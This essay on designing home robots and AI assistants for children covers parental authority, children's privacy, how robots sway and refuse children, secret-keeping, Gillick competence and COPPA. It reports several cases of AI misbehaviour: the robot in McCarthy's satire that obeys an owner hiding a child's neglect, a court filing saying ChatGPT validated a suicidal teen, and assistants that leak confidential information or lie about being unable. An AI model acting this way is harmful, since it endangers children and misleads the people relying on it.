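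The robot could also ask an adult when it is unsure. The babysitter has already answered, so it would have to message the mother. Of the four rules, only this one lets the robot find out what she wants tonight, but it interrupts her dinner, and if she doesn't reply, the robot needs another rule. Language models also aren't especially good at collecting answers from several people. When Yang and colleagues had them arrange meetings, the best model succeeded in 80.1 per cent of cases, and one weak model often settled on a time before asking everyone.

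The robot should probably accept the babysitter's word. She is in charge of the boy tonight and will have to explain to his mother why he is tired, which on Darwall's account is a reason to give her some authority. The worst likely outcome is that the boy is grumpy on Sunday. The robot could switch on a lamp, play something quiet and tell the mother in the morning. It should keep to the limit if the mother has said that it applies to babysitters too, perhaps because the last three gave in. The robot can ask her about this once, before she goes out.

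A robot that only reminds people about bedtime would avoid most of this conflict. The boy could ignore the reminder, and the babysitter could then deal with him. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes sessions in which parents and children planned a robot's reminders together, such as a prompt to brush teeth before bed. A four-day trial in homes followed.

### The robot and the baby

All four rules let a parent overrule a child. *The Robot and the Baby* (McCarthy, 2004) describes a home in which following such a rule could kill the child. The story is a satire, but John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, worked out the robot's reasoning in some detail.

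Eliza Rambo, who is addicted to alcohol and crack, neglects her 23-month-old son, Travis. Her household robot, R781, tells her that he will die without human love, and she tells it to love him itself. She has also told it repeatedly not to contact child welfare. By law, robots must not seem like people, so R781 looks like a giant metal spider, and its makers programmed it not to speak to children under eight or react to what they say.

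R781 assigns a value of −0.883 to Travis's death and −0.900 to letting him believe that a robot is a person, so on those figures alone it would let him die. His mother's order to love him changes the result. R781 can't love anyone, but it counts pretending to love him as a loose way of obeying her, which raises the value of pretending to 0.002 above that of following the rule. It covers itself with a blanket, makes a doll's face and puts on a woman's voice, and Travis drinks from his bottle.

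By the robot's figures, reporting the mother would have been worse than letting Travis die, because privacy campaigners have secured a value of −1.02 for telling the authorities about anything an owner says or does. R781 would therefore have had reason to keep quiet even if she had never mentioned child welfare. When she throws the robot out along with the baby, it obeys, and then refuses to hand him to the police because she hasn't authorised anyone else to touch him. A committee later finds that raising the penalty for imitating a human by 0.05 would have prevented the rescue. Its members can't agree on whether to raise it, but they vote ten to five to have the robot go on caring for Travis. His mother eventually goes through treatment and takes him back.

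Travis survives because his mother happened to swear at the robot in a particular way. A designer could avoid depending on such luck by treating some orders as outside a parent's authority, instead of giving them a value and relying on the total to favor the child. The clearest example is an order to conceal serious harm to a child. Parents have authority over children for the children's sake, as Schapiro argues, and this order protects only the parent.

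Deciding when the robot should act without being asked is harder. Dangerous parents are much rarer than careful ones, so a robot that reported every bruise would mostly report families whose children were hurt in ordinary play. A private helpline would work better for a child who can ask for one, but Travis knows almost no words, and R781 wouldn't have listened to him even if he had known more. For children too young to ask, the robot needs a rule based on what it can observe. R781 had good evidence: Travis wouldn't eat, his hands and feet were cold in a warm room, and his blood was becoming dangerously acidic. Signs like these would justify calling an ambulance, whatever the owner had ordered.

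The rule to ask an adult also needs an exception, because the adult may be the person hurting the child. Automatic alerts to parents, which ChatGPT can send, have the same weakness.

### Secret monitoring and private questions

Most parents who want to monitor their children are very different from Eliza Rambo. *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024) reports what people thought of imaginary home-camera products. One participant thought the Curfew Detector, which would track when a child left her room or the house, would help "keep them safe". A mother said she would find another product, the Remote Chaperone, useful even if her children resisted it. She wanted to give them some privacy but be able to check if she heard that things were going wrong.

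Suppose a father tells the robot to record his daughter's phone calls without letting her know. Being allowed to stand in the hall and listen is a weak reason for having the robot do it for him, because she would see him there and lower her voice. Families rely on that limit, just as they rely on a small child being unable to reach the top shelf, and the robot removes both limits. It would also record her friends, over whom he has no authority.

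The best argument for secrecy is that a girl whom an adult is grooming online may be hiding it, and if she knows the robot is recording, she will take her calls elsewhere. That could justify a short investigation for a specific reason, preferably by trained investigators. It doesn't justify building secret recording into every home robot, because a controlling father could use it as easily as a frightened one. At a minimum, the robot should tell the truth if the girl asks whether it is recording.

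A teenager's questions about her health are simpler to handle. Suppose the sixteen-year-old asks about contraception, and her father has told the robot not to answer and to tell him if she asks. Her question commits nobody to anything, and she could take it to a school nurse. English law accepts that some people under 16 can consent to their own medical treatment, so it would be odd for a robot to withhold the facts she needs to decide. The robot should answer her and not tell anyone she asked. But if she says she has taken an overdose, it should fetch an adult at once. A nine-year-old with the same question needs a simpler answer and some encouragement to talk to a parent, but the robot doesn't need to report her.

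The possibility that the assistant itself may harm a child is a stronger argument for parental control than the claim that parents know best. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) cites a court filing which suggested that ChatGPT had validated the harmful thoughts of a teen who later died by suicide, and a finding that 64 per cent of parents didn't know that their teen had used generative AI. If an assistant can make a teen's state of mind worse, parents can't safely rely on it to decide what they need to know.

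The best argument for a teen's privacy is that a girl who expects her father to read her conversations may stop asking about the things that frighten her. He then learns nothing, and she loses a source of help. Checks on her age can discourage her in the same way. A designer also can't tell from an account which parents are safe, so a feature that shows parents every conversation also shows them to dangerous parents.

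The parents' argument supports having someone outside the family check how the assistant behaves, and alerting an adult to specific dangers. It gives much less support to letting parents read everything. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (2026) suggests an arrangement between full access and none, in which a child can preview what the system will share and a parent explains each request to see more. The family would agree on its rules and record who proposed each one and when to reconsider it. This is attractive for families who get on reasonably well. But a frightened child might agree to anything, so calls to a helpline should stay private even if the child consents to sharing them.

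A designer who chooses privacy can't rely on telling a language model to respect it. *RobotValues* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) used more than 8,000 computer-generated household scenes to test ten models that can interpret images. Each scene had several reasonable actions for a robot to choose from. The models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When instructed to prioritise a value that went against their usual preference, they chose the wrong action about 80 per cent of the time.

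The leaks that Yang and colleagues found in long conversations could also help a persistent parent. Claude Sonnet 5's score for protecting confidential information fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for protection but only 60.4 for helping people who were entitled to the information, so a parent with a good reason to ask might get nothing from it. Keeping no record of the most private conversations is safer, because a parent can't then get one from the robot by asking repeatedly.

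## How children respond to machines and to refusals

When a child instructs an assistant, its answer can influence her. She may change her mind, believe something false or decide not to ask again. Designers need to know how easily machines sway children so they can choose what an assistant says to them, including how it refuses them.

### Three robots and some lines

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked groups of people to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Only one person in each group was a real participant. The others worked for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. The right answer was obvious, but participants went along with the group in 32 per cent of those rounds.

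In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment with three Nao robots, each 58 centimetres tall, in place of Asch's helpers. The robots sometimes looked at the participant after answering, to add a little pressure. Sixty adults aged 18 to 69 took the test alone, with three people or with the robots. When the three people gave wrong answers, the adults made more mistakes, and 83 per cent of those mistakes matched the group's answer. The robots' wrong answers had no such effect.

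The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9 at a primary school, 21 of them alone and 22 with the robots. According to the University of Plymouth, the children scored 87 per cent alone and 75 per cent with the robots. In the rounds where the robots were wrong, 74 per cent of the children's wrong answers were the one the robots gave. Random mistakes would match the robots' answer about half the time, since each round had two wrong lines. When the robots were right, the children with them did no worse than the children alone, so the novelty of sitting with robots doesn't explain the drop.

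Most of the children's answers were still correct. If the 75 per cent score also holds for the 12 rounds in which the robots were wrong, a typical child made three mistakes in those rounds, about two of which copied the robots' answers.

Vollmer and her colleagues accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots in, but reply that robots usually belong to somebody and so can pass on their owners' influence. A girl at home might take a robot's word as her parents' word because they bought it. Another possible explanation is the robots' size. In Bielefeld University's *Children Put on by Robots* (2018), Vollmer suggests that children may have seen the small robots as their equals, while adults did not.

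The experiment didn't include children sitting with other children, so it can't show whether robots sway a child more than her classmates do. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an earlier study in which 85 per cent of 3- to 5-year-olds and 42 per cent of 6- to 8-year-olds went along with three classmates. Those are percentages of children rather than of answers, so they aren't comparable with Vollmer's figures.

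The same paper describes two experiments that help to interpret Vollmer's. In one, four-year-olds conformed more when they spoke in front of others than when they pointed in private. In the other, children repeated an adult majority's wrong answer about which line was longest, but relied on their own judgment when they had to pick the longest one to build a bridge for a toy rabbit. The children in Vollmer's experiment answered aloud, so some of them may have seen which line was right and not wanted to contradict three robots. If a robot asks a child whether the ice looks thick enough, it should let her answer before it gives an opinion.

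Even adults who answer before hearing a robot's answer can be swayed by it. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues, 2025), 17 adults chose the word that best suited a set of images, then heard what two robots would have chosen. When both robots disagreed with them, the adults changed their answer in about a quarter of the trials. Either word suited the images, which may be why these adults sometimes conformed and those in Vollmer's study didn't.

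### When a robot argues

Asch's test puts pressure on people who can see the answer for themselves. An assistant is more likely to mislead a child about something she can't easily check, and it can give reasons for what it says. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi (2026) studied this with 22 students from one technical class in Sweden, whose average age was 16 and a half. Each student worked through a geometry problem with a Furhat robot, a mechanical head with a face projected onto it. In the last part, the robot claimed that one angle was four times as large as another, when it was twice as large. All the students had already produced evidence for the correct solution. If a student disagreed, the robot offered up to six arguments for its claim.

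Fourteen students agreed with the robot, three immediately and eleven after a debate, and eight did not. With so few students, the true share among similar teens could be anywhere from about 43 to 80 per cent. No human partner made the same case, so the students may have been persuaded more by the arguments than by the fact that a robot made them. The robot also finished by asking each student to choose one of the two answers, and some may have agreed just to end the session.

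An experimenter in the room secretly chose the robot's lines from a script. An assistant that runs on a language model could respond to any objection a student raised, though it might also give in sooner. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for later studies, that students who often use conversational AI resist less. They also recommend that robots show uncertainty when their information is less reliable. With an eight-year-old, a robot could say, "I'm not sure, let's read the packet together."

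A robot can influence younger children without saying anything. *Emotionally Expressive Robots* (Zibetti, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which 22 children aged 6 to 11 made a necklace with a robot that looked happy or sad about each bead they picked. The children swapped the bead in 124 of the 132 trials where the robot looked sad, and kept it in 117 of the 132 where it looked happy. They lost nothing by swapping a bead, and the game invited them to consider the robot's reaction, so a sad look might not have made them give up something they cared about.

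A designer should not give a robot a sad face to make a child drop a request, because the child would be giving up something she wants in order to spare feelings the robot doesn't have. A toy company could use the same face to stop her from putting the toy away.

### What children believe about machines

New Atlas' *Alexa vs Roomba* reports a Duke University study in which 127 children aged 4 to 11 watched videos of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and the robot vacuum cleaner Roomba. The children thought neither would feel a pinch, but credited Alexa with thoughts and emotions. Teresa Flanagan, who led the study, attributes this to Alexa's ability to talk. Children of all ages thought it wrong to hit or yell at either machine, though older children were more likely to say that people are free to do it.

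A chatbot with no body can have a similar effect. In *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, children thought a chatbot, SmartBot, was about as able to think for itself and make decisions as a human, Ms. Shelby, but much less able to experience things. Earlier research had found that children typically see machines as less like people as they get older. The study found no such trend with SmartBot, so a designer shouldn't assume that a ten-year-old has stopped believing a chatbot can think for itself.

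These beliefs affect whom children trust. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed 6- to 9-year-olds pictures of robots that were identical except for their colour. The children heard that one robot could think and remember, another could feel love and sadness, a third could feel hunger and pain, and the last could do none of these. In the first study, children rated how much they wanted to be friends with each robot on a scale from 0 to 3. The three robots with some kind of mind scored 2.2 to 2.4, and the one without scored 1.2. The children thought the loving robot was the nicest.

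From about the age of eight, the children were keener to learn from the robot that could think than from the one that could feel hunger. In a later study, they trusted the thinking robot over the loving one on factual questions but not on social ones. Children of that age can evidently match their trust to a machine's abilities if somebody describes those abilities correctly, which a company fails to do when it markets a homework robot as a loving friend.

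Some children also test machines themselves. In *Ask Me Anything* (2025), a seventh-grader called Shandra asked a chatbot questions she could already answer, about the size of a T. rex and which dinosaurs could fly. When it answered correctly, she decided she could rely on it. This was a sensible way to check what the chatbot knew about dinosaurs, but it gave her little evidence that the chatbot was reliable on other subjects, such as which berries are poisonous.

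Some children judge a chatbot by whether it serves its purpose. *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) reports on students aged 10 to 18 who built their own chatbots. Some of them called a chatbot trustworthy because it worked as they had designed it to, even if they had designed it to give wrong answers. This is reasonable, since a prank chatbot that gives correct answers isn't working as intended. But a child who didn't build the chatbot may not know what it was designed to do.

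Adults can also trust robots too much, so a parent may be poorly placed to correct a child's excessive faith in a machine. Borenstein, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Pediatric Robotics and Ethics*, describe an experiment in which a robot guided people to a meeting room, sometimes by way of the wrong room, before an emergency evacuation. People followed the robot in the emergency even when it had guided them badly earlier, often saying they believed it knew more than they did or couldn't fail.

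### How firmly to refuse

The wording of a robot's refusal matters as well as the decision to refuse. If children tend to believe what a robot tells them, they may also believe a mistaken refusal. A ten-year-old who asks about periods and is told that the subject is inappropriate may conclude that she has done something shameful.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams showed 58 adults videos of a humanoid robot, Pepper, teaching two students to play Battleship. One student leaves the room, and the other asks the robot either to give a hint on how to win or to look for money in the absent student's wallet. The robot responds with a mild question about whether the student should be asking for this, or with a rebuke that ends "It's wrong!"

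Viewers found the rebuke much too harsh for the request for a hint. There was weaker evidence that they found the mild question too gentle for the request about the wallet. Their liking for the robot clearly fell only after it rebuked the student for asking for a hint. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a refusal should be as forceful as the violation is serious, and that a robot should err on the mild side. The robot's answer didn't change how wrong viewers thought each request was, so designers shouldn't rely on a rebuke to teach morals.

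The viewers were adults watching someone else be refused, and a six-year-old who is scolded herself may react quite differently. The rule also needs adjusting for children, because it ties the force of a refusal to how wrong the request is, and a child who asks for something dangerous has often done nothing wrong. A four-year-old who wants the bread knife to cut her toast is trying to be helpful. The robot should refuse her every time, without suggesting that she is naughty.

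In *Impact of robot responsiveness and adult involvement on children's social behaviours*, Cameron, Fernando and colleagues (2016) studied fourteen children aged 8 and 9 who were supposed to talk to a robot called Zeno. The robot unexpectedly couldn't recognise the voices of six of them. It apologised and asked them to try again, and when that failed, a researcher talked to it for them. The paper reports that these six felt happier afterwards than the eight who managed alone, perhaps because they enjoyed working with an adult. This is weak evidence, as the group was tiny and the averages printed for two other measures contradict the text. But it is consistent with the idea that a child may not mind a robot's failure much if an adult then helps.

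A robot can also avoid an argument by pretending it doesn't know how to do something. Jackson and colleagues warn that a robot that claims to be unable, when its real objection is moral, may seem to condone the request. The pretence is also a lie, and a child may well discover it. Children like Shandra test a robot with questions they can already answer, and they will notice if it claims not to know how matches work.

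### An eight-year-old and a candle

Suppose an eight-year-old asks the home robot how to light a candle. She has probably watched someone do it, so refusing withholds little information, and she may try it alone if she can reach the matches. The table compares a plain refusal with four alternatives.

| Response | What the robot could say | Works best if | Fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | "I won't help with that." | She was only curious | She tries it by herself |
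| Explaining | "A flame can catch your sleeve, so a grown-up has to be next to you." | She can stick to a rule she understands | She wants the candle badly enough to ignore the reason |
| Safer version | "There's a battery candle in the cupboard. Shall I get it?" | She wants a light or a decoration | She wants a flame to blow out |
| Delaying | "Dad's home at six. You can light it with him then." | The candle is for this evening | There is a power cut and she is in the dark now |
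| Asking an adult | "I'll ask Dad if he can come and do it with you." | He is at home and awake | She is alone |

The best option depends mostly on why she wants the candle, so the robot could start by asking her. If it is for her brother's cake, a battery candle is useless and her father is the obvious person to help. If the lights have gone out, she needs a torch and possibly some company. Asking takes a few seconds and doesn't accuse her of anything.

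The responses also work better together. The robot can tell her why an adult has to be there and then fetch her father, so the refusal helps her get what she asked for. Once he is beside her, it can explain how to do it, including tying her hair back and striking the match away from herself. She has to learn this at some point, and learning at eight with supervision is safer than experimenting on her own later.

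Delaying is the easiest of these to misuse. Telling a child "later" is fair if the robot brings the subject up again when it promised to. If it never does, she will learn that "later" means no and have less reason to wait next time.

A chatbot on a tablet has fewer options than a robot with a body. It can tell a child to ask her father, but it can't fetch him and won't know whether she asked. If she is alone and says she is holding matches, it should tell her plainly to put them down and help her call somebody. A robot with arms could move the matches out of reach, as the robot in Kim and colleagues' test had to move the cup of wine. Taking something from a child is a bigger step than talking to her, and it makes sense only if talking hasn't worked or there is no time to talk.

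A designer would need to test these responses with eight-year-olds, because how tactful adults find a response in a video is a poor guide to whether it will make a child put down a box of matches.

### Keeping a child's secrets

A child who thinks a speaker has feelings could easily take it for a friend and expect it to keep secrets. Borenstein and colleagues raise a similar problem about hospital robots, which can monitor patients for days at a time. They ask whether, and how far, young patients should be able to keep information from their parents or from the people treating them. The answer may differ for parents and medical staff. If a girl tells a hospital robot that she has been hiding her tablets under the mattress, her doctor has to know, but it may be better if the doctor, not the robot, tells her parents.

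A robot should keep most of a child's secrets. It has no reason to report that a seven-year-old has a crush on a classmate or broke the vase. If she says the other girls leave her out at lunch, it can encourage her to tell her mother and help her work out how to begin. It should tell an adult against her wishes only if she is likely to come to serious harm and can't prevent it herself.

How quickly the robot should alert an adult depends on the danger. If a child has swallowed a button battery, it should alert the nearest adult at once. If a neighbour has been touching her and told her not to tell, there is usually time to let her choose which adult the robot tells, but it should tell someone even if she objects. The family could agree on a list of trusted adults when they set the robot up, including at least one who lives elsewhere, and the robot would leave out anyone she says is hurting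 her. It should also ask a question or two before it alerts anyone, because a five-year-old who reports a kidnapping may mean that someone has taken her teddy bear.

A child needs to know the robot's rules about secrets before she tells it anything. A parent can explain them on the first day, but the child will probably have forgotten them by the time they matter. A better time to explain them is when she asks, "Can you keep a secret?" The robot could reply, "Most of them. If somebody is hurting you, or you could get badly hurt, I'll help you tell a grown-up, and you can help choose who." This answer is honest only if the robot's maker doesn't keep a recording that her parents can play back.

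The warning will put some children off. Suppose 100 children each have a serious problem that no adult knows about. If the robot keeps every secret, 40 of them confide in it, and it persuades 10 of those 40 to talk to an adult. If it always tells an adult and warns children that it will, fewer confide in it, but an adult hears about every problem they mention. This policy brings more problems to an adult as long as more than 10 children still confide in the robot. In general, if a robot that keeps secrets can persuade a share *r* of the children who confide in it to talk to an adult, telling an adult brings more problems to light as long as the warning puts off less than 1 − *r* of those children, which is three-quarters in this example.

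This count favours telling too strongly. It leaves out the children who would have got comfort or good advice from the robot and now get neither, and it counts every adult as helpful. It also covers only serious problems. A robot that also reported broken vases would drive children away for no benefit, including some who would later have had something serious to tell it. This is a reason to keep the list of reportable dangers short and easy for a child to remember.

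A robot that promised secrecy and then told an adult anyway would at first be the best at getting children's problems to an adult, because all 40 children would confide in it. But children talk to each other, and once the first few found out, the rest would have good reason to distrust any machine that offered to listen, including an honest one.

### Machines that supervise children

A robot that can call an adult when a child is in danger could also be used to watch the child all afternoon. Borenstein and colleagues cite two objections from Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who have criticised the idea of robot nannies. The first is that children have too little experience to recognise the dangers of complicated machines. The second is that using robots to care for people deceives them and shows a lack of respect.

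The findings about Alexa give the second objection some support, since many children already believe that a talking machine has emotions. A lonely six-year-old whose robot tells her that it missed her may believe it. Borenstein and colleagues reply by asking whether deception is always wrong, particularly when it serves a therapeutic purpose. A robot that seems pleased when a boy manages ten steps after an operation may encourage him to take an eleventh. That defence works for a short course of treatment with a clear goal, but it is much weaker for a robot that looks after a healthy child every day because her parents are busy.

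Borenstein and colleagues also worry that a child cared for mostly by a robot will spend less time with people. They report other scholars' reply that robots could help people talk to each other. A robot does this when it says "Show your grandmother what you made." If it praises the child's drawing instead, the child may not show it to her.

Parents can also trust a supervising robot too much. Borenstein and colleagues define overtrust as accepting a risk because one believes a robot can do something it can't, or accepting too much risk because one expects the robot to reduce it. Suppose a father notices 95 of every 100 dangers in the playroom and a robot notices 90. If their lapses are unrelated, together they will miss only one danger in 200. But if he goes upstairs because the robot is there, it will miss one in ten, twice as many as he would miss watching alone, and his child will be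 less safe than without the robot.

Physically restraining a child is more serious still. A robot that blocks the top of the stairs does the same job as a stair gate, which nobody considers disrespectful. But a gate stops a toddler at one place that her parents chose, while a robot that decides for itself when to hold her back could do so anywhere. Its maker also has a motive to make it too cautious, because her parents may blame the company if she falls out of a tree and breaks her arm, but nobody will sue if she never learns to climb.

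Physical restraint is also hard for a robot to do well. A father who grabs his daughter's arm can feel her pull and see from her face whether he is hurting her, and he has to answer to her and her mother afterwards. A robot may misread her struggling, and it can't be held to account as he can. But it would be hard to defend a robot that let a three-year-old run into the road because its designers had ruled out touching her. The most defensible rule is that a robot may hold a child back only from immediate and serious danger, only for as long as it takes to get her to safety, and must tell her parents each time.

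## Consent and what the law requires

A parent who sets up a home robot usually taps "I agree" once. The company may then treat that tap as permission for the child to use the robot, for the company to collect her data, and for the robot to follow her instructions. Who should give permission, and the age at which a child can give it herself, differ for each of the three.

| Permission | Who can give it for a young child | When she can give it herself |
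|---|---|---|
| To use the assistant | A parent, within the company's terms | No general legal age; many companies set their own, often 13 |
| To have her data collected | A parent | At 13 in the United States, and between 13 and 16 in the EU, depending on the country |
| To a particular act | Whoever has authority over that act | It depends on the act; for medical treatment in England, at 16, or earlier if she understands enough |

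Suppose a mother has given the first two permissions, and her nine-year-old son asks the robot to send his school photograph to a boy he met in a game. Neither permission covers that, because she let the company record her son only so that the robot could answer him. Separate permissions would also let her withdraw one and keep another, for example to have the robot keep reading him stories but stop storing his voice.

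A child's own assent matters too, although the law rarely requires it. The robot could tell the child that it is about to store a sample of their voice, and not store it if they object. Without the sample, it would recognise the child less reliably, but the parents may well find that acceptable.

### The Gillick case

Under English law, a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if the child understands it well enough. The rule comes from *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985). In 1980 the British health department issued guidance that allowed doctors, in unusual cases, to prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under that age, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She lost at first, won in the Court of Appeal, which favoured a fixed limit of 16, and finally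 lost in the House of Lords, which was then the country's highest court.

Lord Fraser thought it "verging on the absurd" that a fifteen-year-old couldn't validly agree to have a broken arm set. Lord Scarman's general rule was that parents' right to decide about a child's treatment ends when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. Both judges quoted an earlier description of parental custody as a right that "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice".

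Scarman wrote that, to consent to contraception, a girl must understand the medical advice and also be able to weigh the moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents, the emotional effects of pregnancy and of ending one, and the health risks of sex at her age. A girl who could consent to having her arm set might therefore not be able to consent to contraception. MDU's *Gillick competence*, guidance for British doctors, therefore tells them to judge each child and each decision separately. ABDO's *Gillick Competence*, written for opticians, adds that a more serious decision requires more understanding.

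Fraser also listed five conditions for a doctor who acts without the parents' knowledge:

1. The girl understands the advice.
2. The doctor can't persuade her to tell her parents or to let him tell them.
3. She is very likely to have sex with or without contraception.
4. Her physical or mental health is likely to suffer without the advice or treatment.
5. Her best interests require him to go ahead without her parents' consent.

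Only the first condition concerns her competence. The others require the doctor to judge her situation, and he must try to involve her parents before he acts without them.

Scarman accepted that a fixed age would make the law more certain, but he rejected one because it would impose limits on growing up "where nature knows only a continuous process". He left it to Parliament to set an age if it wanted certainty. His principle resembles the idea of evolving capacities in the UN Convention, but it lets a competent child make the decision instead of only being heard. It has also spread beyond contraception. In Hansard (2002), a British minister told Parliament that the government understood the case as setting a general principle for consent to treatment.

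### Whether a machine could apply the test

Imagine that a fourteen-year-old asks an assistant to send her medical records to a football coach, who wants them before he picks the team. To find out whether she understands the request, the assistant would have to ask her at least the following:

- What do the records contain? She may remember the broken wrist and forget the notes about her panic attacks.
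- Who could see them after the coach does, and could she get them back?
- What would happen if she refused, or sent only a letter confirming that she is fit to play?
- Whose idea was this, and did anyone tell her to hurry or to keep it quiet?
- What would her parents think, and why hasn't she asked them?

She would have to answer in her own words, since anyone who wants the records sent is likely to say yes to "Do you understand?" If she missed something, the assistant could explain it and then change the case slightly to check that she understood, for example by asking what would happen if the coach forwarded the file to her school. A language model could probably manage this conversation and would have more time for it than most doctors.

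Interpreting her answers is harder. She can ask a second chatbot what to say to the first one. Fluent children would also do better than children who stammer or are still learning the language, even if they understood no more. And a doctor who suspects that someone is coaching a patient can ask that person to leave the room, but an assistant that receives only text can't tell whether a coach is there.

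The larger difficulty is that an assistant can't be held responsible as a doctor can. Scarman was willing to leave these decisions to doctors because they belong to a trained profession with a strict ethical code and would face severe penalties for abusing the power. An assistant has no licence to lose, and if its maker earns money from sharing data, the company has a reason to make the questions easy for a child to pass.

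The assistant could sensibly ask the test's questions, but a pass should not override a parent. The child's answers could determine how much the assistant explains, whether it suggests the fitness letter instead, and which adult it asks her to consult. For small matters, one question is enough, because asking them all before every song would be tedious. A child who fails the test should still be able to get help. Scarman made exceptions for emergencies, for parents who neglect or abandon a child, and for parents who cannot be found.

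### A fixed age for data

US law on children's data sets the threshold by age, regardless of what the child understands. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) defines a child as anyone under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, applies the Act through the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)*. The rule's current text is in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

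The rule covers a commercial online service if the service is aimed at children or its operator has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child. The FTC judges whether a service is aimed at children from such things as its cartoon characters, music, advertising and actual audience. A storytelling app with a cartoon bear is covered from its first day, while a general chatbot is covered once the company learns that a particular user is eleven.

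The operator must then tell a parent what it wants to collect and get consent before collecting it. The method of consent must reasonably ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. For example, the operator may take a card payment, hold a video call, compare the parent's face with an identity document, or ask questions that would be too hard for a twelve-year-old in the same house to answer.

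As an exception, a service may record a child's voice without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately. A smart speaker can therefore tell a visiting six-year-old a joke. But a stored voiceprint, which lets a device recognise a particular speaker, counts as personal information by itself. A robot therefore needs a mother's consent before it learns to tell her seven-year-old daughter's voice from her own, even if the voiceprint is used only to protect the girl.

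Parents may also review any personal information that the operator has collected from their child and have it deleted. This can conflict with a robot's promise to keep most of a child's secrets. If the robot's maker stores an eleven-year-old's conversations, her father can ask to read them, and the rule makes no exception for a father she is afraid of. A designer can avoid this by storing nothing. The exception for speech makes that fairly easy for a robot that answers single questions, but it is much harder for an assistant that is supposed to remember her.

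If a parent refuses further data collection, the operator may end the child's access, so the law partly ties permission to use the service to permission to collect data. But the operator can't require the child to give more information than an activity reasonably needs.

The FTC amended the COPPA rule in 2025. The changes took effect that June, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Personal information now includes voiceprints and facial templates. Operators may not keep children's data indefinitely and must publish a schedule for deleting it. They also need a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's data to other companies, unless the service can't work without the disclosure. As Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025) explains, the FTC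 doesn't regard disclosure for training AI as necessary, so a parent can let a child use a chatbot without agreeing to have the child's data disclosed for training.

The separate consent applies only to disclosure. A company that trains its own model on a child's questions does not disclose them to anyone else, so it may be able to rely on the general consent if it told the child's parents about this use.

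Under the actual-knowledge test, a general service that never asks about age learns of few children and so has few duties, while one that checks may collect a child's data before it knows that it needs consent. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC Issues COPPA Policy Statement on Age Verification* reports that in February 2026 the FTC said it won't act against general or mixed-audience services that collect personal information solely to determine age, provided they give clear notice, keep the information secure, use it for nothing else and choose a reasonably accurate method. Julie Dawson, an executive at Yoti, which sells age checks, argues in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* that changing the rule itself could begin to undo the "paradox". The FTC plans to review the rule with such a change in mind.

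Article 8 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also uses a fixed age, which is 16 by default, but each country may lower it to as little as 13. Germany has kept 16, France chose 15, Austria 14 and Belgium 13, so a fourteen-year-old can consent in Austria but not in Germany. Below the national age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent did so.

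Article 8 applies only when a company offers an online service directly to a child and relies on consent as its legal ground for using the child's data. Companies sometimes have other grounds, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract. Under the regulation's preamble, preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child shouldn't need a parent's consent. COPPA has no equally broad exception. It lets a service collect names and contact details to protect a child's safety, but the operator must then make reasonable efforts to notify a parent.

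A fixed age is a poor measure of whether a particular child understands what a company will do with her data. It is still easier to defend for data consent than for medical consent, because few adults could pass a serious test of their understanding of a privacy policy. The age limit also stops the company from deciding which children are mature enough to consent.

### The Alexa recordings

Amazon began selling the Echo Dot Kids Edition, a smart speaker for children, in May 2018. A year later, children's advocates filmed a child telling the device to remember that she was allergic to walnuts. An adult then tried to delete everything, but Alexa still had the information. The Intercept (2019) reported that the advocates' complaint to the FTC quoted Amazon's statement to Congress that it kept children's recordings for parents to review until the parents deleted them.

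The U.S. Department of Justice sued Amazon in May 2023. In its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), it alleged that Alexa by default indefinitely kept recordings and transcripts of what children said, even when a child had stopped using the device years before. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender.

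According to the complaint, until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, the play button and text also disappeared, but Amazon kept the transcript and continued to use it to improve its products. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for it.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer requests, let parents review them and improve speech recognition. The Justice Department replied that answering a request takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording for ever. After the settlement, Amazon defended the practice by pointing out that parents could choose whether it kept recordings and for how long. That is a fair point about parents who look for the setting, but the default applies to everyone else.

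The case ended in a settlement that July, with Amazon neither admitting nor denying the allegations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) required the company to identify child profiles unused for 18 months and delete the children's information within 90 days, unless a parent asked to keep it. Amazon also had to honour parents' deletion requests, explain publicly what it keeps and why, and stop misrepresenting these practices.

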